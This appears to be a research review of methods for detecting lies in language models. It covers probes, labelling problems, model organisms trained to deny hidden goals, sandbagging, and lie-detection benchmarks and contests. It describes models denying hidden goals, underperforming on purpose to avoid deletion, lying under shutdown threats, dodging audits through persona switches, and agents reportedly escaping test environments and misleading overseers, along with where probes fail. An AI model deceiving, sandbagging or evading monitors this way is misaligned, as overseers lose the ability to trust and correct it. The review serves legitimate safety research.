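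Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood contextual if an evaluator can identify it from the transcript alone. They call all others introspective, and labelling those requires some knowledge of the particular model. Falsehoods about well-known facts, which the paper calls pseudo-contextual, fall in between. If a model says that Paris is in Germany, for example, an evaluator can assume that any competent model learned otherwise in training, so it hardly matters which model said it.

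Researchers can label a transcript once and use it to train probes for many models, because contextual labels apply to any model that can follow the conversation. The training set in *Telling FIBS* contains 163,016 transcripts labelled this way, and the researchers estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong. They had another model, Claude Fable 5, apply a similar definition to the transcripts, so the estimate measures how consistently they applied the definition and doesn't show that every model they probed held the relevant beliefs.

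Introspective falsehoods are harder to label, but reading a model's internals could help most with them. Two of the model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it, so only that model is lying. A monitor that reads only the conversation cannot tell the lie from the honest denial. The researchers therefore trained their probes mainly on contextual falsehoods and used introspective ones as a test.

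### When a probe and its label disagree

One of these tests shows the circularity in practice. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to underperform on maths questions asked in English and to deny doing so. The probe built by Hollinsworth and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.63 on this model's denials, although it scored above 0.9 on five of the eight model organisms.

Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the probe was probably working and the label was doubtful. In their view, the model does not necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. When they first put an example of the underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

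Cooney and colleagues had evidence that the belief was real. Their two maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of maths questions from outside the training data, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. Both findings could be right, because the model may recognise what to do when it meets a maths problem without knowing, in a conversation about its habits, that it does this. Similarly, someone may always start climbing stairs with the left foot and be unable to say so when asked.

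If researchers trust a label when it matches the probe's output and doubt it when it doesn't, no result can count against the probe. The experiment with the added example provides better evidence, because it changes what the model can know and tests whether the probe responds. But the example also puts evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods the probe was trained on. The probe may have improved because the model now believed its denial was false, or because the denial had become easier to classify.

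The Bird Labs organism raises the same issue with less room for dispute. When the system prompt identifies the user as being on the free tier, the probe detects only 2 per cent of the model's denials that it promotes Bird Labs. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" these denials because it takes on a different persona for free users. They had a reason to think so besides the probe's score, since they had designed the training to keep the model close to its original behaviour with those users.

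### The Anthropic Fellows study

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reports the largest attempt to label lies by removing pressure. It builds on *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says it believes when the pressure is removed. This measures honesty separately from accuracy, and larger models in the MASK tests were more accurate but no more honest.

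Hopkins and colleagues produced their labels in four steps:

1. They asked a model a question in a neutral way and recorded its answer as its belief.
2. They asked again under pressure, for example by giving it a role or threatening to shut it down.
3. If the new answer contradicted the recorded belief, they treated it as a possible lie. They also asked questions such as "Are you sure?" to see whether the model would stand by it.
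4. GPT-5 reviewed the possible lies, with full information about the correct answers, to remove borderline cases.

The dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In one setting, a model correctly says that a member of a celebrity family was convicted of a crime, but when prompted to act as the family's representative, it tells a member of the public that the charges were dropped. In another, a model that can find the winning chess move chooses a worse one after reading that it will be deleted if its rating rises too high, and then insists on its choice. In a third, earlier examples teach the model that starred answers are correct, and then a wrong answer is starred. The model picks it and gives a plausible explanation that never mentions the star.

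Review changed about a quarter of the labels overall, and 46 per cent in a setting that tested whether models judge a message differently when it is presented as their own. Part of the problem was that the original labels counted every change towards the user's opinion as flattery, including random ones. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it whenever the wording changes, sometimes towards the user's opinion and sometimes away from it.

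The review also had weaknesses. The researchers chose GPT-5 from five candidate judges by comparing them with one human annotator on at most ten examples in each of seven categories. GPT-5 agreed with her on all ten examples of flattery, but on only seven of ten unfaithful explanations and six of ten cases from games. The researchers instructed it not to infer intent and to look for conflicts with the available evidence. Their instructions also classed omissions and technically true but misleading statements as lying, which is a broader definition than knowingly stating a falsehood. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

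They then trained Google's Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie to answer whether they had just lied, and kept the other half for testing. On familiar types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Combining more types of lie in the training data did not help. Training on lies in which the model denied one kind of ability did transfer to the chess setting, where the model also pretends to be less capable than it is. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost always missed this behaviour.

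Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **The model may not know why it gave its answer.** In the star setting, one process might pick the answer and another might write the explanation. If the two do not share information, the model is inventing a plausible reason and has nothing to hide. In line with this, models did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves.
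- **Some of the lies may be reflexes.** A model with little confidence in its answer might agree with the user because of how the question was worded, without choosing to mislead anyone.
- **The pressure may have changed the model's belief.** A model playing a company's spokesperson may believe the company's story while it plays the part. The detector would then learn to recognise a change of context, which would explain why training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

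Under each of these explanations, some statements labelled as lies were not knowingly false, and the detectors learned to recognise each setting. The researchers did not test this by examining the models' internals. Alternatively, the labels might be mostly right, but different kinds of lie might have too little in common for one detector to learn. Either problem would cause poor transfer, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

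Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training, which suggests that the labels are far from random. But a large model can often produce the correct answer itself, so it can recognise many of these falsehoods from their content, as GPT-5 did when it reviewed them. High agreement between two such models doesn't show that either has identified what the first model believed. The detectors in this study answered in text, so the result doesn't rule out success with probes on activations, though probes trained on the same labels would inherit any mistakes in them.

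### When two labels are the same label

Even perfectly accurate labels can fail to specify what a probe should learn. In most ordinary conversations, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained only on such conversations could be tracking either.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret value, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. When an ally asks, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on these cases to predict one produces an identical probe to training it to predict the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

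The made-up cases below show what happens when researchers train such a probe on allies and test it on rivals. A higher score means the probe favours the value 1.

| Case | Who asks | True value | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

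The probe gets both ally cases right under either description. If it is a truth probe, it should score cases 3 and 4 above cases 5 and 6. It does this for only one of the four possible pairs, scoring case 4 above case 6, so its AUROC is 0.25. If it is a probe for the prescribed answer, the ranking should be reversed, and it gets the other three pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.75.

The two figures always add up to 1 because, with a rival, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth. Each pair that counts against one description therefore counts for the other, and a tie counts as half for each.

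Researchers could easily misread a very low probe score as a sign that a model has learned to hide the truth from the probe. Jayabahu trained a Gemma 2 model with rewards until it deceived rivals every time. A truth probe trained on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the model's last layer. But the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so it may have been tracking that answer all along. When Jayabahu trained a probe on allies and rivals together, it reached 1.000 on the same test cases, so the true value was still readable from the model's internal states.

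The probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not account for all of the improvement. Because the prompt stated the secret value, the probe might have been reading a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu tried a version in which models had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, but none of the models tested on it deceived rivals reliably. The results also don't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Pushing the Gemma model's activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

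Testing a probe on additional honest conversations does not reveal which label it has learned. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two ways of obtaining a probe for each of 14 prompts given to a Llama model. For one prompt, both probes classified every ally in the test data correctly, but on the same rivals their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

A similar overlap affects the common method of training deception probes on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. The label records which instruction the model received, while the researchers want to know whether it lied. With equal numbers of each instruction, the two labels agree at this rate:

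½ × [(1 − rate of lying when told to be honest) + rate of lying when told to deceive]

A model might lie 5 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 85 per cent of the time when told to deceive. If it gets each instruction equally often, labels based on the instruction will match labels based on actual lying in ½ × (0.95 + 0.85) = 90 per cent of cases. The more often a model follows these instructions, the harder it is to tell whether a probe detects lying or the instruction to lie.

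The remedy is to include cases in which the two labels differ. For a truth probe, these are cases in which researchers know the model is deceiving someone. Jayabahu acknowledges that a developer may have no such cases for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving anyone.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five ways to get better evidence despite these problems. They think several are valuable but none is enough alone.

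Statements that a model knows are false are easier to label than deceptive intent, but researchers still need to know what the model believed. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever a trigger phrase appears. The model might know its answer is false, or training might have led it to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right.

Researchers who remain optimistic about lie detection rely most on this approach. They argue that for many factual statements, though not all, experiments can establish whether a model believes them. They think a detector should be able to identify when a model says something it believes to be false, whatever its motive. This argument is convincing for claims about things like the capital of France, where a model gives the same answer across many contexts and has no reason to hide it. It is less convincing for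 a model's beliefs about its own goals. When Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and similar matters, it confessed on 17 to 27 per cent of them to things that nobody had trained it to do.

Researchers can label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but point out that it labels every unstated deception as honest. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and mentions only 60 of them in its reasoning. A detector that catches all 100 would appear to raise 40 false alarms, while one that only recognises talk of lying would get a perfect score. A version of this bias affected a comparison of four detectors by Cooney and colleagues, who kept only transcripts in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. A judge that read the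 reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing, and the other three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of the judge's lead to this selection.

Labels based on a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. Smith and colleagues expect that future models may plan without writing their plans down, or write them in a form that monitors cannot read. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that models can already do more without written reasoning than earlier models could. They also mention several cases in which developers accidentally put pressure on that reasoning during training.

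Smith and colleagues were initially hopeful about model organisms, where researchers decide what the model learns. They concluded, however, that training on examples mainly shapes what a model does, and that researchers still have to check what it believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. In three families, the builders had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The builders of one wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning deliberately underperforming.

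A better check is a task that depends on the belief without asking about it. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to believe that the user was a woman and others that the user was a man, and trained all of them to deny knowing the user's gender. They then asked for translations into French, where "I went" is spelled differently for men and women. Across such tasks, the models built on the newer of two Qwen models acted on the trained belief 78 per cent of the time, and those built on the older one 60 per cent. The researchers did not expect 100 per cent, because a model can often give a reasonable answer without using the belief. They also warn that a careless check can create the belief it is meant to detect, for example by starting the model's reply with part of the answer.

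Even good results on such tasks don't prove that a model holds a belief. Lucassen (2025), in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. Testing with harmful beliefs might help slightly, because a model may refuse to role-play them.

Studying natural cases avoids some of the artificiality, and researchers can compare what working agents say with what they do. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this work, but warn that natural cases have more possible explanations and may be even harder to label. In 2025 they thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues have cited incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead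 people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. Researchers would still have to investigate each incident to rule out a reflex or a misunderstood instruction.

The participants in the FAR.AI workshop preferred a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task without setting off a monitor, and another team, which may question the model, tries to catch it. The first team knows the task, so both teams can find out whether the monitor caught it. To show that the model also lied about the task, the first team would still need evidence of what the model believed. The participants also liked social deception games such as Liar's Poker, where the rules make it clear who is deceiving whom. They gave low ratings to transcripts of models that were simply prompted to deceive.

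Detectors trained on simple cases might still work on the dangerous ones. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, and they note that such hopes have often been fulfilled in machine learning. Hollinsworth and colleagues found some evidence for it, since their probes trained on contextual falsehoods also detected many introspective ones. But without confirmed examples of strategic deception, developers cannot measure how well a detector works on it, so they would find it hard to justify delaying a release because of an alarm that no other evidence supports.

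## Whether deception has a common internal signature

Developers cannot collect labelled examples of deceptions that nobody has foreseen, so they have to train a detector on lies they can label and hope it also works on the rest. That is reasonable only if different deceptions share a pattern in the model's activations. If a false backup report and a false denial of a hidden goal had nothing in common there, an evaluator would need a separate detector for each and would have none for a strategy that nobody had thought of, even though a single internal definition could cover them all.

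### How a linear probe works

Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a model had only two activations instead of thousands. Researchers record both activations for two false claims that the backup succeeded and for two honest reports. The first four rows of the table show these recordings.

| Reply | First activation | Second activation | Score | Above 13? |
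|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | 4 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| False claim of success | 6 | 3 | 21 | Yes |
| Honest report | 1 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Honest report | 3 | 2 | 11 | No |
| False "I don't know" | 1 | 6 | 9 | No |
| False "I don't know" | 1 | 8 | 11 | No |
| Honest "I don't know" | 4 | 0 | 12 | No |
| Honest "I don't know" | 4 | 2 | 14 | Yes |

The simplest way to choose the weights is to take the difference of means. The false claims have average activations of (5, 3) and the honest reports (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives weights of (3, 1), so a reply's score is three times its first activation plus its second. The false claims score 18 on average and the honest reports 8. A threshold of 13, halfway between them, separates the two groups perfectly.

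The last four rows are a kind of reply the researchers did not use in training. In each, the assistant says it doesn't know whether the backup worked. This denial is false in the two rows where it has read the log and honest in the two where it hasn't. Both false denials score below both honest ones, so the probe's AUROC on denials is 0. Researchers call a result below 0.5 inverted. Reversing the scores would fix it, but an evaluator would have to label some denials to know this was needed.

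Despite these failures, the two kinds of lie may have something in common. The second activation is at least 3 in every lie and at most 2 in every honest reply. It had little weight in the original probe because it differed only slightly between the false claims and the honest reports. If the researchers train a new probe on all eight replies, the lies average (3, 5) and the honest replies (3, 1.5). The difference gives weights of (0, 3.5), and the new probe ranks every lie above every honest reply.

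The other common method, logistic regression, turns the weighted sum into a probability:

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. With the weights (3, 1) and b = −13, a reply that scored 15 gets a probability of 0.88 and one that scored 11 gets 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A real model has thousands of activations, often more than there are training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data equally well but can give different probabilities for a new kind of lie.

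### From truth directions to deception probes

Early work looked for truth rather than deception. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used a method that needs no labels, which Levinstein and Herrmann later criticised. The method answered yes-or-no questions with an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. Filling a prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but did not lower the method's accuracy on that model. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found evidence that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements along a line in their activations, and introduced the difference-of-means probe for finding that line.

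In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to detect the intention to deceive from a model's internal activations. They told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". They trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish the two instructions, and cut off the end of each statement so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests that included hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming.

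Two later findings qualified this success. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in how the published code set the alarm threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies the probe caught on a role-play test from 96 to 73.2 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Other researchers found that probes of this kind often flag harmless fiction, which suggests that they partly detect whether a model is stating facts or making things up.

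### Lies that a general probe misses

The 2025 tests covered few kinds of lie. Later that year, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, which covers more. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open-weight models. In one dataset, a model tries to convince someone of a falsehood about itself. In another, a model that has learned the user's gender denies knowing it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions perform close to chance on most of these datasets when the threshold is set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers.

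The hardest dataset consists mainly of false denials of knowledge, in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question although other tests show that it does. On it, the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies. A probe that Al Zami and colleagues built the same way from the model's middle layer usually scored lies higher than honest replies, but none of the lies scored high enough to be flagged.

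*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the datasets, using a model made by Mistral. For each dataset, the table compares the AUROC of a logistic regression trained on other material with that of a probe trained on half of the dataset and tested on the other half.

| Kind of lie | Trained on other material | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood about itself, told to convince someone | 0.84 | 1.00 |
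| Denial of knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denial of hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison is not exact, because the probes in the last column had an advantage. They read the activations after a further question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" filled in. Still, the activations clearly contained information that separated each kind of lie from honest replies, and probes trained on other data often failed to use it. A more flexible probe that also used pairs of activations did no better on average.

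### One probe for each kind of deception

If no general probe works, developers could build a specialised probe for each kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). They first trained 2,000 probes using the 2025 recipe, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the part of the reply the probe read. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results.

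The researchers then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

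The largest gain was on known facts from the MASK honesty tests, where a probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC from the standard probe's 0.374 to 0.697. The standard probe sometimes got these cases backwards. In one, the prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may have treated honesty as deceptive when the role called for a lie.

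The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each specialised probe after seeing which one did best, and some would have beaten the standard probe by luck. They therefore split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance, so the differences between the probes are partly real. In a separate test, they used generated examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three for only eight kinds, though it beat the standard probe for 12.

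Scores from the specialised probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were also closely correlated, with coefficients between 0.84 and 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the model probably has a small number of directions for deceptive intent. The probes may instead detect what kind of instruction the model received, since this is what their training labels recorded.

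Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes to match. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. This may work well for known threats, but it requires developers to list each kind of deception in advance, which internal definitions were supposed to make unnecessary.

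### Prompted and trained liars

In most of these tests, a prompt told or pressured the model to lie. Evaluators are more worried about models that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues compared the two. For prompted lies, they asked 31 models trivia questions under 128 system prompts, half encouraging honesty and half encouraging lies. The models ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For trained lies, they used their 13 model organisms.

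They tested the 2025 probe and two other detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning. For their own "did you lie?" probe, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at the yes-or-no answer. For the third detector, they ask 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and look for a pattern that indicates lying in how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". The table gives the median results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies recognised as honest.

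| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors got much worse. The 2025 probe still ranked trained lies above honest replies fairly often, but its threshold, set on ordinary conversations, no longer separated them. On prompted lies, however, every detector tended to do better on more capable models, so a developer who tested only those could wrongly conclude that detection was becoming easier in general.

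Trained lies may be harder to detect because training changed the model, or because the lies are about different things. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. The 2025 probe and the unrelated questions still performed near chance, so these detectors had trouble with this kind of lie even without special training. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its failure on the trained version probably came from the training. Two detectors can therefore fail on the same model for different reasons, and only one of those reasons is that the kind of lie was unfamiliar.

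### The Aletheia's Quest contest

In July 2026, two research groups, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, ran a lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for three families of models, including versions trained to lie. One track allowed only black-box methods, and the other also let teams use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

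The research group EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month. Its linear probes often did well on the development data but fell to chance or below on new data. After the contest, the team ran five of the probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but gave a clearly inverted result on at least one. The team concluded that the probes detect real signals whose relation to lying changes with the situation.

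Its black-box method reached an average AUROC of 0.926, close to the 0.945 of its white-box method. In the black-box method, a smaller model answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then split that reply into separate claims and judged whether any was deceptive. The white-box method added the suspect's own verdict. The team showed the suspect its conversation as if it were someone else's, asked whether the last reply was honest, and measured the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". A linear probe contributed only when the conversation involved tools and the smaller model found no claims to check. The small improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether lies share a pattern in the activations.

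On the final day, another team overtook EleutherAI, scoring about 0.97 on the white-box track and 0.95 on the black-box track. Al Zami and colleagues report that the method that later won the white-box track on hidden test data also used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

The black-box scores may partly reflect the judges' own knowledge. EleutherAI suspects that most of the contest's lies concerned facts about the world, which a judge can check against what it knows. The team tested this kind of judging on 120 conversations in which a model gave exactly the same reply to a trivia question: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." In half of them, the model had answered the question correctly in all five earlier attempts, so the reply was false. Three judge models still distinguished the false replies from the honest ones, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. A judge's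 own ability to answer the question predicted which replies were false even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models trained on similar text tend to know the same things, so the judge could guess what the other model knew. That wouldn't help it detect a hidden goal, which it has no reason to share.

### Probes that detect hidden goals

The strongest evidence for a common signature comes from probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on FIBS, their dataset of 163,016 transcripts. The dataset covers 28 families of material, from ordinary chats with a false answer added to games in which models deceive each other. Its falsehoods are mainly contextual. The researchers also tested whether the probes could detect introspective falsehoods, which can't be identified from a transcript.

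They compared four designs. The simplest averages the results of linear probes on several layers. The largest, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers at once, along with every piece of text in the last exchange, and can learn which combinations matter.

The researchers also changed what the probes measure. After the reply, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No". The final score is the "Yes" score minus the "No" score. Suppose a lie scores 0.7 with "Yes" and 0.2 with "No", while an honest reply on a suspicious topic scores 0.6 and 0.8. The "Yes" scores are similar, but the differences, 0.5 and −0.2, are far apart. The topic raised both of the honest reply's scores, so subtracting one from the other offsets its effect.

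In the test with hints from a supposed answer key, the model was asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and the researchers filled in both possible replies. Using the difference in scores between the two, the axial probe distinguished almost perfectly between cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer and cases where it had not, except in the smallest models. Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions that Chinese models sometimes answer truthfully and sometimes falsely. All four probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Because the true and false answers came from the same questions, a probe could not succeed by recognising the topic.

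The hardest test used eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each has a hidden goal or habit that it denies. The researchers asked each one about its own goal and about goals it did not have, removed its written reasoning, and checked whether an axial probe trained for that organism could tell the false denials from the honest ones.

| Organisms | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five organisms, including the one that promotes Bird Labs | 0.904 to 0.997 |
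| Secretly assumes the user is a man | 0.83 |
| Secretly assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 |
| Deliberately underperforms at maths | 0.63 |

The researchers dispute only the maths organism's label. They doubt it because the probe did much better once the conversation contained an example of the habit. They also used a tool that describes activations in words to support their view that the model may not believe it has the habit when asked. If they are right, the model's denial was not a lie, so there was no lie for the probe to detect. If the label is right, the probe missed a lie about a habit that the conversation did not show.

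These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, who found most detectors near chance on the same seven organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on far more varied data and compared each organism's answers to a filled-in follow-up question. They also kept only denials for which the model's reasoning supported the label. The measures differ too, since balanced accuracy depends on a threshold and AUROC does not. But the 2025 probe's AUROC on trained lies was only 0.75, so the choice of measure does not explain the whole improvement.

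On the political questions, the simplest probe did about as well as the larger axial probe on most models. The probes could also outperform text-based monitors at spotting sabotage by AI agents, and they improved with more training data.

### Asking the model instead

A much simpler method worked about as well as the axial probe on the hidden goals. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

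This can work even if a model that has lied almost always says it was truthful when asked. Suppose it answers "Yes" 98 per cent of the time after a false denial and 99.9 per cent of the time after an honest one, and "No" otherwise. A reader would learn almost nothing from a single answer, but "No" is 20 times more probable after the false denial (2 per cent against 0.1 per cent), so a detector that uses the probabilities can tell the two apart.

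The result supports a common signal, since the same short question works for several unrelated goals. It also weakens the case for probes here, because an evaluator can get the same information from the model's output probabilities. The probe could still be useful if training taught a model to control those probabilities more tightly than its activations, but these organisms do not show whether that would happen.

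### One denial under two personas

A probe that reliably detects an organism's false denials to one group of users can miss most of its denials to another. The organism that promotes the fictional company Bird Labs does so only to business customers, but it denies having this goal to both business customers and free users. The probe's AUROC for these denials was 0.997 with business customers and 0.75 with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, it flagged 94 per cent of the denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of those to free users.

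Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's persona with free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is right both times, because the denial is an honest mistake under that persona and a lie under the other. The same model would still promote Bird Labs to a business customer.

An internal definition based on what the model believes when it speaks gives the same answer. But an evaluator who asked about hidden goals only while posing as a free user would not find the model saying anything it believed false at the time, and might approve it. She would have to know which persona to question, and the hidden goal might be her only clue to that. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept this limit and say it currently holds back ambitious audits before release. Al Zami and colleagues mention that a model could similarly deceive people by switching to a persona that doesn't know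 the answer, so that no persona ever lies.

### What a successful probe detects

A probe that works on many kinds of deception may be detecting one concept common to them all, a combination of several separate signals, or something that merely tends to accompany lies. These explanations predict the same scores on familiar tests but different scores on unfamiliar ones.

Some studies found a shared signal that ordinary probe training misses. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios. It reached AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on a test of deliberate underperformance. They then restricted the probe to a few of the directions along which activations in the role-play data varied most. With 8 to 15 well-chosen directions, it did nearly as well on these tests as probes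 trained on them.

The original probe did not rely on most of the useful directions. Yoo and Skapars chose these directions using labelled examples from the new tests, which an evaluator facing an unknown kind of deception would not have. When they had a language model choose from written descriptions instead, the probe recovered 78 per cent of the possible improvement on one insider-trading test but only 25 per cent on underperformance.

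*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well among five types of true and false statement but did not detect lies told to flatter someone. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists. The paper also found that flattering lies were more like other falsehoods in models that had not yet received their final training as chat assistants. The signature may therefore depend on how developers trained a model, in which case a probe that detects every known type of lie today might miss some after the model's next update.

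Even a single kind of deception can leave many traces in a model's internal states. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions and trained a probe to tell the arguments apart. They then repeatedly deleted the direction the probe used and trained another, finding about 20 such directions in a small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A network can store the same information in many places, so this does not mean that the larger models had 100 concepts of deception. Some of the directions might also reflect how people write when they defend a wrong answer.

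A large probe trained on 28 families of lies could learn a different pattern for each family, so its success on those families would not show that they have anything in common. Its success on hidden goals, which were not in the training data, is better evidence of a shared signal. But the shared element may come from the follow-up question, which leaves the model with a claim to have been truthful that it has reason to regard as false, whatever the original lie was about. This could be good enough for an evaluator, because different deceptions would not need to look alike while they happened if the model represented afterwards that it had not been truthful. The method would still miss a model that had come to represent its false claims as true, or one in a persona that did not represent the deception.

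The probe might also do well by detecting practised denials, without detecting any belief. Developers trained each organism to deny its own hidden goal, so the false denials were also the ones it had practised. Practice is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the maths organism had practised its denials too and the probe did poorly on them.

Al Zami and colleagues found a clear case of a detector responding to something that only correlates with deception. They had models play deceptive and honest characters and used the difference between the average activations for the two as a detector. To improve it on denials of hazardous knowledge, they added characters who falsely claim not to know things. The AUROC rose, but mainly because the detector now responded to the words of a denial. When they compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all said "I do not know the answer", the detector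 did no better on Llama than random directions could.

They then built a detector that could not use the wording. They wrote the same denial of knowledge after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private, unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference between the model's average internal states for the two sets. This detector separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth. It detects whether the model knows the answer, so it can expose a false "I don't know" but would not reveal a lie about anything else.

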